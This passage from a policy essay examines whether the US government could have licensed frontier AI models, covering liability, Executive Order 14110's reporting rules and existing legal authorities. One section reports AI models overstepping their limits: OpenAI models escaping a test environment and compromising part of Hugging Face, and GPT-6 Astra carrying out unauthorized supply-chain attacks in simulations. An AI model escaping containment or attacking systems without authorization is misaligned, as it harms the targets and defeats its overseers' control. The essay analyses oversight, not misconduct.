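The paper said that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate, and it did not call for licensing immediately. It said that licenses for the AI systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks, and that hasty rules could become outdated and hamper safety research. Its more urgent advice was to develop standards and tests and give regulators more information. The White House could follow much of that advice with a reporting requirement.

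### Why a report would not be enough

Even a reporting requirement that works perfectly gives officials no power to stop a release. A company that told the Commerce Department about a dangerous capability and weak safeguards could still release its model the next week.

Anderljung and Korinek raised this problem after Biden signed his executive order. They thought the president's emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair business practices or the Energy Department's controls on weapons information might help. But those powers were designed for other purposes, and it was unclear whether the government could use any of them to stop a model's release.

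Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, wanted a regulator or an independent evaluator to review advanced AI models before release and hold back the dangerous ones until they were safe. In many industries the government can act after a product is sold, because the manufacturer can recall it, as carmakers do with faulty cars. But an AI model stolen or leaked even once might be impossible to stop from spreading, Matheny argued in an August 2023 *Washington Post* article summarized in GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). Meta, for example, had been unable to remove its leaked LLaMA model from the internet.

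This argument is strongest for models that are stolen or released with open weights. A company that offers a model only through its own website can still block users, add safeguards or shut the model down, though it may act only after someone has obtained the help they needed for an attack.

A license would also put the burden of proving safety on the company, as drug approval does. Anderljung and Korinek preferred this because companies understand their models much better than regulators do. But this approach works only if the regulator can define what counts as safe enough, and in 2023 the tests were immature.

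### A model that fails a biological-weapons test

In a hypothetical case, a company has just trained a model and wants to publish its parameters. Outside biologists find that the model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and the company's safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

If the company needed a license to develop the model, it would have had to secure the parameters and arrange the test beforehand. It would now have to give the result to the regulator, who could refuse to allow the release. Anderljung and his colleagues suggested that if nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, a company should not deploy the model, should protect it from theft and should consider deleting it. If some uses were safe, the company might instead allow only those uses, check customers' identities and restrict further training. It could also remove the dangerous capability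 and apply again. The main drawback would be false alarms, which would keep a useful model from medical researchers. The license would fail if the test missed the danger or someone stole the model anyway.

If the law relied only on liability, the company could publish the parameters that afternoon. The failed test would still give it a strong reason not to, because victims could later use the result in court as evidence that the company had foreseen the misuse and been careless. But they would first have to connect the attack to this model. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this may be difficult, and that some courts might blame only the attacker. A judgment could also take years, while copies of the model continued to circulate.

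Lawsuits also deter too little when a disaster is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the release carries a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, its expected loss is at most 0.2 percent of that, or $100 million. Even with perfect courts, the threat of a lawsuit would justify spending only that much on prevention.

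### Licensing chips, training and release

A regulator can refuse to license a model's release only if it knows that the model exists. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a broader system that would address this problem. The government would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the creation of the models, and it would also license their spread to other people. According to the paper, a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation.

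An undated memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, describes the same design in more detail. Anyone who gathered more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would need a license and would have to maintain good cybersecurity and report large training runs.

A developer would need another license for a training run above roughly 10²⁷ "bit operations," which the memo placed just beyond the frontier at the time. A bit operation is a smaller unit than the floating-point operation used in Biden's order. If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer would have to use methods that made the model less likely to escape or help design weapons, and keep the model isolated until the safety checks were complete.

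After training, independent evaluators would decide whether the model qualified for a release license. A company that let people use the model only through a website would face lighter requirements than one that published the parameters, because it could still improve the safeguards after release.

The three licenses depend on one another. Anyone can upload a model anonymously, so a release license is hard to enforce unless officials know who is training powerful models. That is easier to learn if they know who has the chips, which are physical objects that few companies make or buy in large numbers. But controlling chips does not reveal whether a model is dangerous. A developer might also evade the training threshold by splitting a run into smaller parts, so the government would still need to review the finished model.

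*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which Microsoft would get a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would get one to train a model there and another to release it. The paper also describes simpler systems. One would use a single license for the whole process, and another would require a license only at release but make the company show that it had trained the model safely.

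Critics doubted that licensing could work for long. A 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers had trained it in two months on 384 chips, well below the memo's limit of 1,000, and the essay estimated that this could cost less than $1 million. Training also gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The essay concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most, and that governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

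Falcon was less capable than the models that supporters wanted to license, but the point about falling costs is a good one. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which falling costs steadily increase the number of people with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability. Licensing is therefore better understood as a way to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. The value of the delay depends on whether people use it to fix software, screen orders for dangerous DNA and build other defenses.

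### Could lawsuits and existing agencies do the job?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks that liability law could address disasters too large for companies to pay for by making them pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, which injures 100 of them and does $100,000 of harm to each. Ordinary compensation would total $10 million. If the jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would award each victim another $20 million in punitive damages. Those damages would total $2 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe.

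Punitive damages would have some advantages over licensing. A jury would know how the system had failed, while a regulator would have to estimate the risk in advance. Companies that expected to pay for all the risk they created would also have a reason to invent better safety methods instead of just meeting the official standard. Weil admits that courts would have to change their rules. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times the actual harm, and in his example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

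Weil's plan also depends on small failures happening before large ones, but the first serious misuse of the biological model might be the catastrophe itself. He partly deals with this by suggesting that companies with potentially dangerous models should have to buy liability insurance. A company that could neither get insurance nor set aside enough money of its own could not deploy its model. This is close to a license, with an insurer making much of the decision. Weil also accepts that open-weight models may need direct regulation. His disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore partly about who should judge a model before its release.

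Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability alongside regulation because courts can adapt to new cases and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

Existing financial regulators can also police AI in lending, the FDA can review it in medical devices, and many harmful uses are already crimes. Anderljung and his colleagues supported industry-specific rules but thought they would leave a gap, because the person who misuses a general-purpose model may be a criminal or work for a hostile government. An agency that supervises hospitals or banks has little control over such a person, and none over whether the developer releases the model.

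### Was the danger speculative?

In 2023 the most serious dangers were largely predictions, as Anderljung and his colleagues acknowledged. Critics could fairly object that the government would be licensing products because of capabilities they did not yet have. Supporters replied that if the government waited for a dangerous model, it might have no way to stop it from spreading. Tests in 2025 and 2026 provided much better evidence about these predictions.

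Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems. On its biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 percent, and the best models scored far higher. In chemistry, the experts scored 48 percent, and models were catching up fast. AISI also found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is direct evidence that AI can help with a dangerous task. But writing a plan is only part of making a weapon, and AISI cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory.

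The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reported that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it too. The network had no active defenders, so success does not prove a model could break into a well-protected company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The 2023 paper made a similar prediction about unexpected capabilities.

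Models also improved faster than the testers expected. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long human experts take to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

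The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges and 39 percent of hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and later gave it that rating. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

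Models have also caused trouble before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (discussed in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). A license that applied only to release would not have prevented this, but a development license might have helped if it had required stronger isolation during tests. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

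These results make it hard to dismiss the 2023 concerns as speculation, especially about cyberattacks. They do not show that the White House should have required licenses in 2023, when none of this evidence existed and even licensing's leading supporters thought it might be too early. Nor do they show that a licensing agency would make good decisions. AISI found many of these capabilities without any power to license models, which suggests that governments can learn a lot from testing alone, although testing cannot stop a company from going ahead with a model.

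The evidence on how fast capabilities spread supports both sides of the licensing debate. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier. AISI later found smaller gaps in cyber capability, though it did not know whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A gap this short makes it more urgent to examine a dangerous model early, but it also limits what an American license can achieve alone, because developers elsewhere might publish a similar model within a year.

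## What the Biden White House required instead

The White House was already talking to the leading AI companies when Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. On May 4, 2023, twelve days before his testimony, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Biden joined briefly to stress that companies have a "fundamental responsibility" to make sure their products are safe before release, according to the White House (2023). *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI strategy, reports that officials also told the executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry.

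### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Reed's office worked with the companies on a list of promises they might accept, and Biden announced the result on July 21. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promises closest to the licensing plans were to test before release and to share information about risks. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, includes both.

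The companies promised red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. The testers would look for ways a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. They would also look for harms to society, such as discrimination. The executive order listed much the same dangers three months later.

The promise about information was looser. The companies would work toward telling one another and governments what they learned about dangerous capabilities and about users' attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum they would set up or join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. The companies did not agree to send any particular agency a report by any particular date.

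They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish accounts of what their models could and could not do.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies did not name a test result that would make them hold a model back. An Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2023) noted that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Some critics called the document toothless. Administration officials responded that it was what was possible in a month, according to the profile of Reed.

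Officials presented the promises as a stopgap. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), calls them "an important first step," and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action" while it worked with companies on immediate steps. According to MeriTalk, though, a White House official had told reporters in July that there was no timeline for an executive order.

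### Section 4.2 of the executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, but section 4.2 put new duties on developers of frontier models. The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose those duties under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, 2023). Some lawyers thought companies could challenge this use of the law.

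The main duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined these, roughly, as broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The Commerce Department would work out the technical details and update them regularly. Until then, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

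These companies had to report to the government on their training, weights and tests. They had to describe any current or planned training, so officials could learn about a model before it existed, and the physical and digital security around that training. They also had to say who owned and possessed the weights and how the company protected them from theft.

Companies had to report their red-teaming results and explain what they had done to improve safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards, was to write guidance on how to test. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

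On testing, the order codified the July commitments only in part, although Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* described it as codifying them. The companies had promised to red-team their models. Section 4.2 required them to report the results but did not separately require them to run the tests. Before NIST finished its guidance, a company that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons could apparently comply by reporting that it had not.

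The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" but specified no interval. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, planned to send developers "ongoing surveys" about how they built advanced models and kept them safe and secure. Saif Khan, the department's senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies, described this plan in written testimony to a House committee that December (Khan, 2023, *Statement of Saif Khan*).

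Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, though real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum. The reports gave the government some of the information that supporters of chip licensing wanted, but no control over who could have the chips.

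Section 4.2 called for stricter rules for foreigners. Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold the service would have to supply the same information, and the American company would have to cut off any that refused. The White House used a different statute for these rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Even so, a reseller would only have to file its reports, and no official would decide whether the training could go ahead.

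### No consequence for a failed test

Section 4.2 gave Commerce a rule about which models were covered and a right to see the data, but not the rest of a drug regulator's powers. It contained no standard that a model had to meet, no procedure for approving or rejecting one, and no consequence for a bad result. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully withholds information that the government has demanded under the Act can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A company could therefore be punished for hiding a failed test, but nothing in section 4.2 prohibited it from releasing the model.

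The company also did not have to wait for a reply. Section 4.2 of the order does not mention public release, although the White House's fact sheet promised that the order's measures would ensure that AI systems were safe before companies made them public.

Within days of the order, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) listed a licensing regime among the things it left out, and said it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) asked several experts what would happen after a failed test. Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research center, said it was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected the government to block the model or even order the company to delete it, and thought the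 Defense Production Act was broad enough to allow that. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought using it that way would be a stretch.

If Hammond was right about the law, the president had a power he could use if needed. But the order did not include any plan to use it, and a developer could not have known which results would lead the government to do so. The government would have had to make that decision during an emergency and then defend it in court.

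The reports could still have been useful, because officials who learned of a dangerous capability could have warned other agencies, pressed the company in private or taken the evidence to Congress. As Toner described the order's basic philosophy, a few companies were telling the government that they did not understand their own systems and that the systems might be dangerous, so the government was asking to know more.

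Other parts of the order prepared for stronger rules. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction and, according to Harris and Jaikaran, recommend how to regulate or oversee the models concerned. Another provision required officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Such a mandate would have applied to the operators who used AI, which is closer to what IBM's Montgomery had asked for than to Altman's plan.

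### From the first surveys to revocation

The 90 days ran out on January 28, 2024. The next day the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report vital information, especially the results of safety tests. Commerce did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders could not tell how much it had learned. Commerce later called the exercise a pilot survey.

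NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The administration had also announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Its staff could then run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's report, but the agreements did not give the institute any power to delay a release.

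On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent regulation that would have replaced reporting on "an ongoing basis" with a fixed schedule. Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any very large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. The proposed reporting requirement was clearer than the one in the order, but after almost a year of working on the subject, Commerce had still not proposed a standard for models to pass or a period in which it could review them.

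The public had until October 11 to comment on the proposed rule, but Commerce did not issue a final version before the change of government, and the rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through an order called *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 had lasted less than 15 months, and the deadline for imposing the reporting duty had passed less than a year earlier. Three days after the rescission, Trump signed his own AI order, which directed officials to review all agency actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

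### What officials said about the choice

Biden's officials described the order in different ways, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the boldest claim for it. On October 31, 2023, the day after the signing, she told CNBC that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions "and to allow us to judge whether that's enough." She added that Commerce planned to hold the companies accountable. A listener could easily have concluded that her department would be able to reject a company's precautions.

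When Khan appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on December 13, its Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, complained that the order's use of the Defense Production Act was moving the country toward a permission-based approval process. Khan replied that Commerce did not see it as an approval process and that it was "really just an information gathering exercise," Axios reported.

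Raimondo was promoting a new policy, and Khan was reassuring a critic who thought it went too far, so both had an audience to please. The text supports Khan. Raimondo's staff could judge whether a company had done enough, but section 4.2 gave them no way to act on that judgment.

Neither of them was explaining why the White House had chosen reports over something stronger, but other officials came closer to giving reasons. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, testified to a House subcommittee on September 14, 2023, while the White House was still drafting the order. She said everyone wanted safe and effective AI systems, but among companies and researchers "nobody actually really quite knows how to do that." She wanted NIST and the technical community to develop methods for judging AI systems as reliably as people already judge physical products. A regulator without such methods would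 have trouble deciding which models to approve, which is a reason to put research and information first.

Prabhakar also told the subcommittee that existing law could deal with some of AI's risks and that others, which she did not specify, would probably require legislation. According to Toner, who attended a briefing before the order's release, a senior official said there that the president had told his team to find every lever and pull it. If so, the White House thought it was using all the authority it had, and the lack of a license would reflect legal limits more than preference. But this is a secondhand account of an unnamed official, who may have been trying to make the policy sound ambitious.

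Reed explained to his profiler that "the main thing we're saying" was that every company had to take responsibility for the safety of its products. Biden had told the chief executives the same thing in May. This principle is compatible with licensing, since drug companies are also responsible for the safety of their drugs, but it does not require the government to check a product before it goes on sale.

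Reed had called for the repeal of Section 230, and Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition policy, said Reed had wanted from the beginning to restrain the excessive power of Big Tech. A federal privacy bill failed in Congress in 2022, and Reed's profiler thought this had shifted technology policy toward the White House, whose powers were limited but did not depend on Congress. Wu called Reed "a legislative realist." Such realism would help explain why Reed put his effort into an executive order, although neither he nor Wu connected the privacy bill with licensing.

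Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press in January 2024, as the first reports came due, that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before their release. He said companies had to meet that bar. Like Raimondo's comment, this implied more control than the order provided. In a June 2024 interview, available on Audioboom, he counted the voluntary commitments and the order among the past year's progress.

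Buchanan was more reflective in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Klein said the administration had done very little to hold the technology back and had asked only for safety data. Buchanan replied that some intellectual humility was needed, because a government has to understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He said the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and that its successors would have to decide how to calibrate regulation. By then he had a record to defend and Trump had revoked the order, but his answer matches what Prabhakar had told Congress before the order existed.

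None of these officials said that the White House had considered licensing, or gave a reason for leaving it out. Khan came closest, but he only denied that the order was an approval process. Nobody asked Prabhakar about licensing at her hearing, though Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their framework six days earlier. The White House did not answer Henshall's request for comment before his article on the order's limits appeared. No known on-the-record statement by a Biden official explains why the White House did not seek a licensing requirement, so the usual explanations all rest on indirect evidence.

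## The explanation from law: no statute authorized licensing

The legal explanation is that President Biden could not order the Commerce Department to license AI models because Congress had never given it, or any other agency, the power to forbid building or releasing them. *The AI Executive Order*, a note to clients by the law firm Morrison Foerster, states that a president who uses an order to compel a private company must point to a power in the Constitution or a statute. The Constitution gives the president no general authority over American software, and he could not create and fund a new licensing agency by himself. On this account, the White House used the strongest power it could defend in court, which was the power to ask companies for information.

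The most thorough search for an alternative is a July 2024 paper by Bullock and colleagues. They asked whether existing law could support the broad licensing system they had in mind, from chips to release, and their short answer was "no." They examined 15 legal powers, deliberately including some far-fetched ones. A 1934 communications law, for example, lets the president shut down certain devices in a national emergency if they emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Read literally, the provision covers many modern computers, but no president has ever used it.

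No statute authorized licensing, but several laws would have given the government some of a licensing agency's powers. Applying each law to the company described earlier shows how far those powers went. That company wants to publish the parameters of its finished model even though the model failed a biological-weapons test. A licensing agency could forbid publication.

### Section 705: the power to demand information

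Executive Order 14110 cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) only in general terms, but the wording of its reporting rule followed section 705 of the Act. That section entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) quotes further text that lets the president require reports and record-keeping and inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises, or property." The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to the enforcement or administration of the Act.

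An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defense. The bureau finished a survey of supply chains for communications technology in 2022. It had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

Suppose the company tells Commerce on Monday that its model failed the test and that it will publish the parameters on Friday. Commerce could demand the full test data, question the company about its safeguards and send inspectors to its offices. If the company stalled, the department could issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Officials could alert the White House and the intelligence agencies, or ask the chief executive for a delay. Warning the public would be harder, because section 705 bars officials from publishing information a company has supplied in confidence unless the president finds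 that withholding it is against the interest of the national defense.

If the company went ahead on Friday, it would not violate section 705 and would owe no penalty. The Act's maximum penalty of $10,000 and a year in prison applies only to willfully withholding information. A false report could also break the general federal law against lying to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

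Commerce could have gained some time by asking for reports earlier. The rule it proposed in September 2024 covered training runs planned for the next six months, which might have given officials time to persuade a company to wait or to find another law that could delay the release. But Section 705 did not let Commerce require companies to wait until officials had read the reports, because that would have restricted the release itself, and the section provides only for reports, records and inspections.

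### Title I: the power to direct production

Title I of the DPA does let the government give orders to industry. The president can make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the power over contracts to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

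Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to turn Title I into a partial license. Commerce could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that did not to put other work ahead of frontier models. Both methods would give officials some control over training but less over the release of a finished model, because publishing a file takes almost no chips or labor that the government could redirect.

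Both would also have been new. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the Biden administration did not use it even during the pandemic. To control the civilian supply of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced AI chips were hard to buy in 2023, so the first finding might have been possible. The second would have been hard to justify, because the armed forces did not need the chips and the government would have been rationing them to keep companies from making dangerous models.

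Samuel Hammond, the think-tank economist who expected the government to block a model that failed its tests, thought the DPA was broad enough to let it do so. Title I offers the best support for his view. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to guidance from the federal committee that coordinates the use of Title I, agencies can use it to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. If a company was about to publish a model that could help start a pandemic, a president could argue that ordering the company to use its staff and computers for safety work promoted the national defense. A judge might be reluctant to overrule the president so close to the release.

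Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force general counsel, thought it would be a stretch to use the Defense Production Act this way, and the Act's history supports him. Presidents have generally used it to get more of something, such as minerals, vaccines or baby formula. An order to make less of a product, or none, would do the opposite. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War, yet during that war the Supreme Court still refused to let President Truman seize the steel mills. Hammond's reading might have supported a single order in an emergency, but it was a weak legal basis for a permanent agency that reviewed every frontier model.

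Section 708 of the DPA also lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense, with the president's approval, and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could have agreed on shared safety standards or on a pace for larger training runs. They call this a "pseudo-licensing regime," but a company that wanted to move faster could have declined to join.

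### Export controls and published software

Commerce already licensed exports of AI hardware. Its Export Administration Regulations cover more than 3,000 kinds of items that companies need a license to export, either to any country or to certain ones. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Commerce can also impose license requirements quickly. In August 2022 its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the company needed a license, effective immediately, to sell certain chips to China and Russia. Nvidia later modified its chips to fall outside the limits, and the bureau restricted the modified versions in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the AI order.

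The regulations can also cover software, and in January 2025 Commerce applied them to some unpublished model weights. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export, so a license requirement for model weights could affect any laboratory with foreign researchers, even one that sold nothing abroad. The regulations also require Americans to get a license before they "support" the development of biological weapons. Support includes any service that they know may assist that development, so giving a customer access to a model might qualify in some circumstances.

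The company in the example would probably qualify for an exemption, because the regulations generally do not apply to software that is "published," which means "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." The government could therefore require a license to sell a secret model to one foreign customer, but generally not to give the same model to everyone in the world, even though the free release is more dangerous if the model can help make a weapon.

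This exemption is in Commerce's own regulations, so the department could have tried to narrow it, but doing so would have raised a First Amendment problem. In the 1990s the government required licenses to publish encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens. (The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.) Bullock and colleagues think the government might have a better case for restricting model weights, because people cannot read them and they are only instructions for a computer. But they also stress that the law is uncertain, and Commerce would have needed to win the argument that weights are different before it could refuse any release.

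### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) even includes the word "licenses." The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He may then regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise." The Supreme Court quoted these words in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs.

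Bullock and colleagues explain how this could produce a partial license. Foreign companies might have to follow safety rules before selling an AI model in the United States, and American developers might have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The rule for American developers could have given the leading companies a strong reason to comply, since they sell their models around the world and would not want to lose foreign customers.

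IEEPA's main limit is that it covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. The law might not cover a company that trained a model in Texas and sold it only to Americans. It also exempts "information" and "informational materials," and it is unclear whether model weights count. The exemption would probably most help a company that gave its weights away, because posting a free file looks more like publishing than trade.

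Biden's order did use IEEPA for its rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. It relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Those rules were much less controversial than the reporting requirement for American developers. Bullock and colleagues think this was partly because presidents have more authority over foreigners and because Trump had used IEEPA similarly in January 2021. Both parties also wanted to keep advanced AI from China.

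### Federal contracts

The government can also set conditions on what it buys. The federal procurement statute lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" to achieve an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing. Standard contract clauses already require sellers of refrigerators and air conditioners to report on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bullock and colleagues suggest a clause that would forbid contractors to publish any sufficiently advanced model until a review had found it safe. This would amount to a licensing requirement for companies that do business with the government. They think courts would probably uphold safety conditions in AI contracts.

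In 2022 and early 2023, however, three federal appeals courts upheld injunctions against Biden's requirement that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated. A safety clause would at least have been more closely related to the product the government was buying.

A company could still avoid the clause by giving up federal contracts. To close this gap, the government could forbid its contractors to do business with companies that ignored the safety rules. Bullock and colleagues considered such a ban novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court. The ban could have put pressure on OpenAI through Microsoft, which was its main investor and a large federal contractor.

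Contract conditions are the hardest of these powers to reconcile with the claim that the law left Biden no choice. Without a new statute, they could have let officials refuse permission for a release, at least for some companies. The White House was also willing to attach conditions to federal money. The same executive order set up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and recipients of federal research funds would have to follow it.

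### The FTC's consumer protection power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. The commission can sue before any injury happens.

The FTC had already used this power to build rules for data security without a specific statute. It sued companies that protected customers' data badly, and most of them settled by promising better security and outside audits. A few also had to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues think a similar campaign against careless AI developers could have produced something resembling a license, one company at a time, though they regard this approach as a stopgap.

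The FTC would have had trouble stopping Friday's release. It would have had to convince a court that publishing the weights was unfair to consumers, although the victims of a pathogen might never have used the company's products. Commentators have called consumer protection an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, and the FTC had little experience with such dangers. It is also an independent agency, so the order could only encourage it to act. Its power to study an industry and demand confidential business information would have been more useful, but using it would only have duplicated the reporting rule.

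### The major questions doctrine

An ambitious lawyer could have combined these powers and read each of them broadly. Two recent Supreme Court decisions made that risky.

In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court considered the Obama administration's plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency had read this to include shifting electricity generation away from coal, which would have given it great influence over the country's energy supply. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly granted such a power. They told courts to consider the "history and breadth" of the authority an agency claims and its "economic and political significance," and to hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to confer it.

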